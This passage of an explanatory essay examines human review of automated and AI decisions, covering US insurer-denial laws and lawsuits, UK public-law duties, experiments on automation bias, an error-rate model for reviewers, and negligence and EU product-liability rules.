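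Several American states impose a narrower and more concrete duty on health insurers, which often refuse to pay for treatment on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, allows software to assist with reviews of medical necessity but not to deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

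Arizona's version, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. Texas goes further on paper, prohibiting the use of an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". Read literally, this could rule out a denial in which a doctor follows the system's recommendation. Arizona's wording would permit that denial if the doctor also used independent judgement.

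These laws require human review only for denials, so insurers can still approve claims automatically. This directs clinicians' time to the patients who stand to lose most. Insurers also have a financial reason to catch mistaken approvals but no comparable reason to catch mistaken denials.

Two lawsuits show what legislators were worried about. One followed a 2023 ProPublica investigation of the insurer Cigna, whose software flagged claims where the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. ProPublica reported that they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, whereas ten minutes per claim would have taken 50,000. Cigna said the process was a simple way to sort routine claims and didn't stop anyone getting care, because the reviews came after treatment.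 In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the patients' case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, go ahead.

Before the new Act, California already required a qualified clinician to make medical-necessity denials at many health plans. A clinician could arguably meet that requirement just by signing the denial. The Act also lists what the clinician must consider, and nobody can consider those things in 1.2 seconds.

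The other case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, concerns software that predicts how long an older patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. Patients' families allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions to cut off payment against the advice of the patients' doctors, and disciplined staff who deviated from the predictions. If that is true, the reviewers had no real authority to override the software. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide.

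The complaint alleges that patients win more than 90 per cent of their appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. The success rate is a poor estimate of the overall error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If so few people appeal, appeals probably can't replace a proper review before a claim is denied.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. The contract claims survived because the insurance documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Such claims are useful for patients whom state laws don't reach, including those in many employer-funded health plans. But they depend on what the insurer promised, and a company could reword its documents. Both rulings decided only that claims could proceed,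 not whether the insurer had done anything wrong.

### The official's duty to inquire

Under British public law, an official making a decision must ask the right question and, in Lord Diplock's words, "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". This duty, which doesn't mention technology, is named after a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council had dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish selective grammar schools. The education secretary ordered it to carry out the plan, which he could do only if satisfied that the council was acting unreasonably. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him because he had no adequate basis for that conclusion.

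Suppose software flags a benefits claimant as probably hiding a partner's income. The officer handling the claim can't simply accept that conclusion if the evidence behind it is missing and a reasonable official would have looked for it. She might need to find out what triggered the warning and ask the claimant for an explanation. If her department knew such warnings were often wrong, relying on one without checking would be harder to defend.

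Unlike Article 14, the Tameside duty applies to the decision-maker rather than the product, and it does not depend on a list of high-risk systems. But it is undemanding, because courts let the public body choose how, and how thoroughly, to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiry sufficient. An officer who spends five minutes on the claimant's records may well satisfy it. A claimant who wins usually gets a fresh decision, which may have the same outcome as the first.

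A related equality duty can require officials to investigate the system as well as the individual case. South Wales Police used facial recognition in public places, and an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the duty because it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The officer's check did not remedy the breach, and the court noted that people also make mistakes in identifying faces.

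### Three jobs with the same name

The clinician, the British official and the overseer under Article 14 all oversee a machine, but they do different jobs. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein criticizes research and policy for treating all oversight as the same, and distinguishes the overseer as final decision-maker, as system operator and as supply-chain input. The table applies these labels to examples.

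| Form | Example | What the person can change | What usually lies beyond their power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision-maker | A clinician reviewing a denial, or a benefits officer | The result in one case | How the software works |
| System operator | An overseer under Article 14 | Whether the system runs and whether anyone uses its output | The system's design and the deployer's staffing |
| Supply-chain input | A contractor who grades an AI model's answers | The data that the developer uses | Any decision about a particular person |

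A final decision-maker needs the file and enough time to read it. An operator, who may never see a file, needs alarms, a view of how the system is performing and the authority to shut it down. Training someone for one job does little to prepare them for the other. One person can hold both jobs. For example, a bank employee may approve individual loans and also be expected to notice that the software has begun to refuse everyone from one district. She can't easily see that pattern if she only looks at one application at a time.

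The contractor in the last row is the furthest from any decision. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes the hundreds of contractors who read users' prompts and grade answers for OpenAI. It cites a report that several of the company's contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Such work may improve a model, but a person the model later harms can't ask the contractor to reconsider.

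Goldenfein argues that organisations use these forms as management tools, to balance compliance with efficiency and to distribute liability. The Cigna allegations fit this argument well. Formally, the medical directors made the final decisions and had the power to approve any claim. If they signed denials in batches at 1.2 seconds each, their role was closer to supplying the signature the company needed before it could refuse to pay.

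## How well people correct algorithmic decisions

A reviewer with real power to overrule a machine will correct some of its errors, but she will also overturn some outputs that were right. Three numbers determine whether she reduces errors overall:

- *e*, the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong;
- *d*, the share of those errors that she catches and corrects;
- *f*, the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns.

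The errors she misses make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all cases, and the errors she adds make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is therefore

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose a bank's software is wrong about 5 per cent of loan applications, and an employee who reviews its outputs corrects 40 per cent of the errors but overturns 3 per cent of the correct outputs. Out of 10,000 applications, the software gets 500 wrong. The employee corrects 200 of these but adds 285 new errors, so the total rises to 585 and the error rate rises from 5 per cent to 5.85 per cent.

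Review reduces errors only if she corrects more than she adds, so *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. The break-even point is *f* = *ed*/(1 − *e*), or about 2.1 per cent in the example.

| Machine's error rate | Break-even *f* if she catches 40% of errors | Break-even *f* if she catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.40% | 0.81% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.08% |

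The more accurate the software, the fewer correct outputs a reviewer can overturn before she makes the results worse overall. If the software is wrong once in a thousand cases and she corrects 40 per cent of its errors, she will add more errors than she removes if she overturns more than about one correct output in 2,500.

Review reduces errors if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. In the example, 200 of her 485 overrides (41 per cent) are right. A bank could estimate this percentage by auditing only the overrides, which is much easier than searching thousands of accepted outputs for missed errors.

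The formula assumes that each decision is a yes or a no, so overturning a wrong output produces a right one, and that someone can establish which answer was right. It also counts all mistakes equally. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as overturning a correct output, the break-even point is ten times higher, at about 21 per cent, and the employee in the example is well worth having. This is one reason to review only an insurer's denials, as several American states require.

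Finally, the formula treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but they vary. A more suspicious reviewer will usually catch more errors but also overturn more correct outputs, and people may behave differently as a machine gets better or worse.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound classifier

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The paper describes them as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were residents. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was correct on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, then 50 per cent, and none of the last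 ten.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the sound before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is a common proposal for reducing automation bias, and the researchers expected it to help.

In the first block, participants classified 81 per cent of the sounds correctly, so their review raised the error rate from the system's 10 per cent to 19 per cent. By the last block, their accuracy had fallen to 58 per cent. Every recommendation in that block was wrong, so they caught 58 per cent of the system's errors, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Participants who had first formed their own view caught 52 per cent, while the others caught 65 per cent.

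People in the own-view-first group answered about as accurately without advice at the end as at the beginning. In the last three blocks, their unaided answers were better than the ones they gave after seeing the advice. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the system. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

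The last block is hard to interpret because the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. They meant this as an extra clue that something was wrong, but it may have confused people. The blocks also always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed. With 24 people in each group, the gap between 52 and 65 per cent is weak evidence that forming a view first does harm, but the trial counts against relying on that step as a safeguard.

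Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The stricter one is that the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, and the looser one is that they should do no worse than the person alone. In their study, participants working with the AI did no better than the AI alone when the system worked well, and did worse than a person alone when it didn't.

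Radiologists have done no better with mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Older research cited in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) found that experienced physicians overruled wrong advice about mammograms in 52 to 67 per cent of cases. The 40 per cent catch rate in the loan example is therefore not especially pessimistic.

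### Recruiters and lenders who ignored good advice

Reviewers can also rely on a machine too little, which raises *f*. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals then chose one person from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. Recruiters earned more if the person they chose had done more sums, and lenders earned more if the person had repaid more.

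About a third of the professionals made their choices without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. But when the AI clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and they earned no more than people without AI. The benefit of following the AI may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants on which to test the models.

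The professionals followed the generic AI, which discriminated, as often as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. Germans still tended to prefer German applicants and Italians to prefer Italian ones, and what the professionals had said they wanted in an applicant affected their choices as much with an AI as without one.

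Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That is correct on average, but participants still gave the generic AI's advice enough weight that its discrimination carried over into their decisions, even though they lost most of the benefit of its accuracy.

Something similar may happen in radiology. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. A blurred image can mislead both a doctor and an AI system, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings.

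### The average over hundreds of experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. If the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One research team used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy for three different tasks, including these two:

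| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, the AI's error rate was 27 per cent and the final error rate was 10 per cent, so people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes. In the hotel review task, they must have overturned at least 5 per cent of its correct answers. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, a hypothesis that fits both results.

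This finding is also a problem for laws that require a human reviewer. Adding a person has tended to reduce accuracy when the machine already does the job better than the person checking it, which is the situation Bainbridge described. In more than 95 per cent of the human–AI systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does.

The successor to the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in almost entirely different and more recent experiments, all with generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The 2024 analysis had given some reason to think that the problem might be fading,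 because it found no overall effect in either direction among experiments from 2022 and 2023, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025).

AI agents screened the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis, and its authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also vary so much that an average can't predict what will happen at a particular bank or hospital. Still, the results make it hard to assume that adding a person to a good system will improve it.

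### When reviewers did correct the machine

Some trials have had better results. In a randomised trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students working with a language model diagnosed patients more accurately than students or the model did alone. Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, describes a trial in which cardiologists checked draft reports on heart ultrasounds without being able to tell which drafts an AI had written. The AI's reports were no worse than human ones by the trial's standard, and AI assistance made reporting more consistent. This is good evidence that having cardiologists check AI drafts can save time safely, but it doesn't establish how many wrong drafts they would catch.

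The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors in real work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide whether to investigate calls about possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each referral from 1 to 20 for the estimated risk that the child would be taken into care or that someone would call about the child again. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

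Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, but about 30 per cent of the rest. They investigated high-risk families about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct. After an investigation, the agency offered services to more than half of the families in the 11 to 15 group whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that group. The "true" score was itself only a prediction, but the services offered suggest that the workers were responding to real need.

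Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk referrals for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all marked referrals and 57 per cent of those the tool had marked only because of the fault. Some of those families may have needed an investigation for other reasons, but the wrong scores clearly still influenced workers' decisions.

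Several things may explain why these workers did better than the participants in the heart-sound trial. The hotline workers had heard the call, which the tool hadn't used, and they could look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. The trial participants had only the recording that the AI was supposedly judging. Everyone at the hotline had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, whereas almost half of the trial participants had no professional experience. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

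The task probably mattered too, because the risk score was one consideration among several, and a worker could disagree with the tool's recommendation without deciding that the tool was broken. The workers don't appear to have discovered the fault, which continued while they corrected many of its effects one family at a time.

### Why errors get past people

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, someone acts on bad advice, like a doctor who orders a biopsy because the software wrongly flagged a scan. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research which found that complex tasks and time pressure each increase people's reliance on such systems. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that junior staff are more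 likely to agree with wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that more training gave strong protection, but the size of the effect is uncertain with so few participants.

Rare errors are also hard to catch because checking for them starts to look pointless. Suppose software is wrong once in a thousand cases and a reviewer checks 100 cases a day. She will meet an error about every ten working days. If she catches 40 per cent of them, she will catch one about every five weeks. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) warns against relying on doctors' watchfulness for this sort of work. Most of the experiments here used far higher error rates, such as the 12 wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms, so they may overestimate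 how many errors people would catch in a system that is usually right.

Heavy workloads make this worse, especially if the machine produces many false alarms. In April 2025 two men allegedly carried firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground past AI scanners and a manual search. The scanners flagged people who might be armed, and staff then searched them. Early accounts suggested human error, but Chiodo and colleagues point out that the staff may have had to search many harmless people in a short time before the match, and may have stopped taking the scanners' alerts seriously.

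People also override machines selectively. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on bail in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a low or moderate risk score when the defendant was black. In Maryland, where human errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations, judges tended to accept those that were too lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were too harsh. Selective overriding isn't inevitable, since the Allegheny workers showed no clear difference by race or neighbourhood poverty in how they treated the highest-risk referrals. The error formula doesn't measure this selectivity, because two reviewers might have the same *d* and *f* even if one of them makes nearly all her mistakes at the expense of one group.

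Reviewers often get no feedback that would help them improve. A lender who refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan. Professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre complained that they couldn't judge their own performance or the AI's, and asked for guidance on when to override it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most left out design features that would help participants learn, such as telling them how their decisions turned out. The meta-analysis's poor average result might therefore partly reflect participants who never had a chance to learn when the AI was wrong, though many real reviewers don't get that chance either.

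### What a reviewer can fix and what only the organisation can

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human involvement into five categories. The first two columns of the table follow their list, and the other columns apply it to the division of work between a reviewer and her employer.

| Where the failure lies | Examples | What the reviewer can do | What she can't do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI components | Unexpected inputs, changes in the system's behaviour | Correct single cases and report them | Find the pattern, repair the system or withdraw it |
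| Process and workflow | Too little time or authority, late warnings, unrealistic expectations | Ask for more | Change staffing, deadlines and powers |
| The human–machine interface | Incomplete outputs, confusing screens, poor training | Look for the missing facts elsewhere, if she has access | Redesign the screen and provide training |
| The human component | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage | Take care, and admit when she is tired or unsure | Limit shifts, measure performance and protect people who object |
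| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws or public expectations | Very little | Change the rules, which may take a legislature |

Only the fourth row concerns the reviewer herself, and even there her employer would have to provide much of the remedy. The categories also overlap. A reviewer may be tired because of staffing, for example, so an investigator who stops at "human error" may miss the earlier causes.

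The Notre-Dame fire involved four of the five categories. The vague alarm message was an interface failure, and leaving a new employee unsupervised was a process failure. When the guard found no fire, the employee called his manager instead of the fire brigade, and the manager didn't answer. Chiodo and colleagues count the employee's hesitation as a lack of courage, though a man on his third day might reasonably have thought he needed permission. Finally, fire alarms in France don't notify the fire brigade automatically, because of the risk of false callouts. A more alert employee might have saved time, but he couldn't have changed the alarm's wording or the national rule.

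The Allegheny and heart-sound results fit the first row. In both, people corrected some wrong outputs but mostly did not recognise that the system had gone wrong. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice such failures because they can track results across many patients.

### Which remedies work

Telling people how reliable a system is can improve their decisions, depending on how its performance is described. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating its overall accuracy didn't improve decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. A system that is right 96 per cent of the time overall may be right only 70 per cent of the time about patients like the one a doctor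 is treating, and the second figure is more useful to the doctor. A hospital needs enough past cases with known outcomes to calculate it.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but it compared separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. The reanalysis of the 74 papers may help reconcile these findings. In it, explanations were associated with better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone when participants also learned the outcomes, and with worse results when they didn't. A plausible reason is that people who never learn whether an explanation was right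 can judge it only by how convincing it sounds. The researchers call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a fair AI removed the gender bias in people's choices but not the nationality bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and clear rules on when to override the AI. The experiment didn't test either measure.

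In older research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, holding people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. Accountability gives people more reason to check an algorithm's output, but seems unlikely to help someone who has no independent information to check it against.

Dividing the work between a person and an AI looks more promising than having the person repeat all of it. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned them separate subtasks in advance. These showed a small gain over the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, but it could easily have been due to chance. In the larger 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with significantly better results. A bank, for example, might let software calculate affordability and have an employee phone applicants whose records are incomplete. The employee would then add information the software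 lacks, which the Allegheny workers also had.

Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests that an organisation test its own reviewers by planting known errors among their cases and measuring how many they catch. This would estimate *d* under ordinary working conditions and might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, although Neely reports no trial of the method. The bank would have to keep planted decisions from reaching customers. It would also have to plant outputs it knew to be correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

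## Who pays when oversight fails

Even a good reviewer misses some errors, and someone has to bear the loss. Suppose a private clinic uses software to estimate how likely it is that patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. It rates one man as low risk. The doctor on duty confirms the rating after 15 seconds and sends him home, where he has a heart attack that permanently damages his heart. He could sue the doctor, the clinic, which employs her and deployed the software, or the software's provider.

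In EU countries, a person who claims compensation for someone's fault must typically prove harm, fault and a causal link between the two (Botero Arcila, 2023, *AI Liability in Europe*). American negligence law has much the same requirements. A claim against the provider can also be based on a product defect, which doesn't require fault.

| Defendant | What the patient must prove | How the doctor's presence helps him | How it hurts him |
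|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | She was careless, and a careful review would have prevented the harm | A court can examine what she did | She may have had no realistic way to catch the error |
| Clinic, for its own conduct | It was careless in choosing the software or organising the review | Her workload and training are evidence | The clinic can present the review as a reasonable precaution |
| Clinic, as her employer | She caused the harm carelessly in the course of her work | He need not show that managers did anything wrong | If her review was reasonable, this claim fails |
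| Provider | The software was defective, and the defect caused the harm | She can testify about what the software showed her | The provider can argue that it sold a tool for doctors to check |

A reviewer can therefore make a victim's claim easier. If the software had discharged the man automatically, no employee would have made a careless decision that day, and he would have to look for fault in earlier choices, such as the purchase of the software. People design, select and deploy these systems, so that fault may well exist, but it is harder to find than a 15-second entry in a log. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider also stresses how many human choices go into an AI product, but finds that the law offers very few remedies against companies that make unsafe products.

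### How much care is enough

American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while the man who should have been on board was ashore, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone there. Under Hand's test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

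*B* < *P* × *L*.

Most precautions only reduce a risk, so *P* should be the reduction in probability. Suppose a clinic's software makes 10,000 decisions a year, and having a doctor check them would lower the error rate by one percentage point. Most errors lead only to a second visit, but a few are much worse, and the average loss is $2,000. The check costs $120,000 a year. It would prevent 100 errors and spare patients $200,000 in losses, so a clinic that leaves it out is negligent.

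The test applies to each extra precaution separately. The table assumes that the software alone is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and that a second check costs as much as the first but lowers the error rate by only another 0.3 percentage points.

| | Errors a year | Loss from errors | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 500 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| One check | 400 | $800,000 | $120,000 | $920,000 |
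| Two checks | 370 | $740,000 | $240,000 | $980,000 |

The second check would save $60,000 and cost $120,000, so the clinic can reasonably do without it. The first check is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by at least 0.6 percentage points. A reviewer who adds more errors than she removes, like the bank employee who raised the error rate from 5 to 5.85 per cent, would fail the test even if she worked for free, although a statute may still require her review.

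Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the negligence test breaks down when software detects patterns no clinician can see. The burden of verifying such an output is practically infinite, so a doctor who doesn't verify it isn't negligent. That seems right for a single scan, but the clinic could still compare the software's ratings with its patients' later outcomes, and a court could estimate the cost of doing so.

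Htin proposes replacing vague expectations of watchfulness with measures a court can verify. Deployers would have to train staff on how the system fails and show them when a case is unlike the system's training data. They might also make reviewers record their reasoning before seeing the score. Developers would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless they had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Companies would then know in advance what the law required, but they could comply by adopting measures that don't work. In the heart-sound trial, for example, doctors caught no more errors when they had to form their own view first.

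The Hand test also doesn't determine which party should take the precaution. Htin uses the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. If 50 clinics each spend $120,000 on checking, the total is $6 million. If the provider could reduce errors as much by spending $500,000 on testing and better warnings, it would make more sense to hold the provider liable.

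### A signature without control

Fault also depends on what the doctor was able to do. Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta compares Spanish and French law in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). She argues that a signature doesn't establish fault, and asks whether the reviewer had real control over the process and actually used it. Her four conditions of effective control can be applied to the clinic:

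1. Access to relevant information. The doctor could open the man's heart trace and blood results, and not just the rating.
2. Functional understanding. She knew what the software was for and when it tended to fail.
3. A real possibility of contradiction. She had time to disagree, and managers didn't penalise doctors who did.
4. Effective power to intervene. She could keep him in the clinic or order another test.

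If all four conditions held and the doctor still spent only 15 seconds on the case, her fault is fairly clear. If the screen showed only a rating, or the clinic gave her 200 patients in a shift, the clinic looks more at fault than she does. Silva Urdaneta doesn't automatically shift liability to the clinic or the provider, because a court would have to find out who controlled the condition that failed. Logs give the doctor no control, so they are not a fifth condition, but without them it may be impossible to prove any of the four. Silva Urdaneta treats the AI Act's oversight duties as possible evidence of what reasonable care requires, but breaching them would not by itself create civil liability.

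The patient also has to show that a better review would have made a difference, and evidence that people often miss errors makes this harder to prove. Suppose experts agree that a careful doctor would have caught this error four times in ten, and that prompt treatment would have prevented the damage. If the court asks whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm, as English courts generally do for medical injuries, the patient recovers nothing from the doctor.

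French courts can instead compensate a lost chance, and Silva Urdaneta's analysis allows for this where appropriate. If the damage is worth €100,000, the man would receive €40,000. Either way, a careless reviewer is liable for less when a careful review could have achieved less. The clinic, however, relied on a check it should have known would miss most errors, and the man can argue that it should have bought better software or ordered a blood test for everyone.

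Who pays for the doctor's fault depends on the country. In France, an employer can't escape liability for an employee's fault by showing it chose and supervised her carefully. An employee who stays within the task she was given is generally not personally liable to the victim, so the man would sue the clinic. Spain's Civil Code lets an employer avoid liability by proving it took all reasonable care to prevent the harm, but Spanish courts rarely accept this defence. The doctor can also remain personally liable there. English and American employers are usually liable for their employees' carelessness even when the employers themselves are not at fault. These rules may not help the man if the doctor is an independent contractor, as many doctors in private hospitals are.

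### Suing the provider without proving fault

The patient could avoid much of this by suing the software company under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A correction published in May 2026 clarified that it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so nobody could rely on it before then. The 1985 directive still governs older products, but it was unclear whether stand-alone software counted as a product under it.

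The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now expressly treats software as a product. Its preamble adds that this includes software customers use over the internet, and that AI providers count as manufacturers. A clinic that develops software for its own use is also a manufacturer, and one that substantially modifies someone else's product can become liable as a manufacturer.

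The patient must prove damage, a defect and a causal link. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A wrong rating isn't enough, because software that misses one heart attack in a thousand may be as safe as anyone could expect. Several rules make the proof easier:

- If his claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. If the provider refuses, the court presumes a defect.
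- The court also presumes a defect if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A product that lacks logging equipment the law requires would qualify.
- Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage of a kind typical of that defect.
- If proof is still excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that he shows the point in question is likely.

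The provider can rebut all of these presumptions. For the last one, the patient must show both technical complexity and that the presumed fact is likely, though Htin describes it as if complexity were enough. The patient need not explain how the AI system works. Requiring only likelihood is a large concession in countries whose courts normally demand near certainty, but it may change little in Ireland, where civil claims already need only be more likely true than not.

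Under Article 13, a manufacturer remains liable for all of the damage when a defect and a third party's act or omission together caused it. So the provider's likely argument, that the doctor should have caught the mistake, doesn't reduce what it owes the patient. The doctor is a third party in relation to the patient, and failing to intervene is an omission, though the article doesn't mention reviewers. If a European court applied this rule to a crash like the one in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the carmaker would owe the bystanders their whole compensable loss, whereas the Florida rules made Tesla pay a third of it.

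The court can reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, so an inattentive driver who hurts herself has a weaker claim than the pedestrian she hits. If national law allows it, the provider may also recover part of the money from the clinic after the patient has been paid. The doctor's conduct then matters in the dispute between the provider and the clinic.

The doctor's role could still affect whether the software counts as defective in the first place. A provider can argue that the public is entitled to expect only a tool that is safe when a doctor checks it. The patient has a good reply, because under the preamble warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes the mistakes of someone who isn't concentrating. A provider that knew busy doctors would confirm its ratings in seconds would struggle to claim that it expected careful checks. No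 court has yet decided how far this argument goes.

The directive does not help most victims of bad administrative or financial decisions. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. The preamble excludes purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination unless another covered harm occurred. OQ would have had to seek compensation for a breach of the GDPR instead. The same gap affects AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which makes customers bear losses from an AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries the agent causes, but not for purely financial losses.

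### The directive that would have helped with fault

The abandoned proposal for an AI Liability Directive was meant to cover some of these cases, through fault-based claims against deployers as well as providers. Article 1, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, limited it to the burden of proof and the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), Cristina Frattone explains that a court could have presumed causation once the victim had shown the other elements of the claim. National law would still have defined fault.

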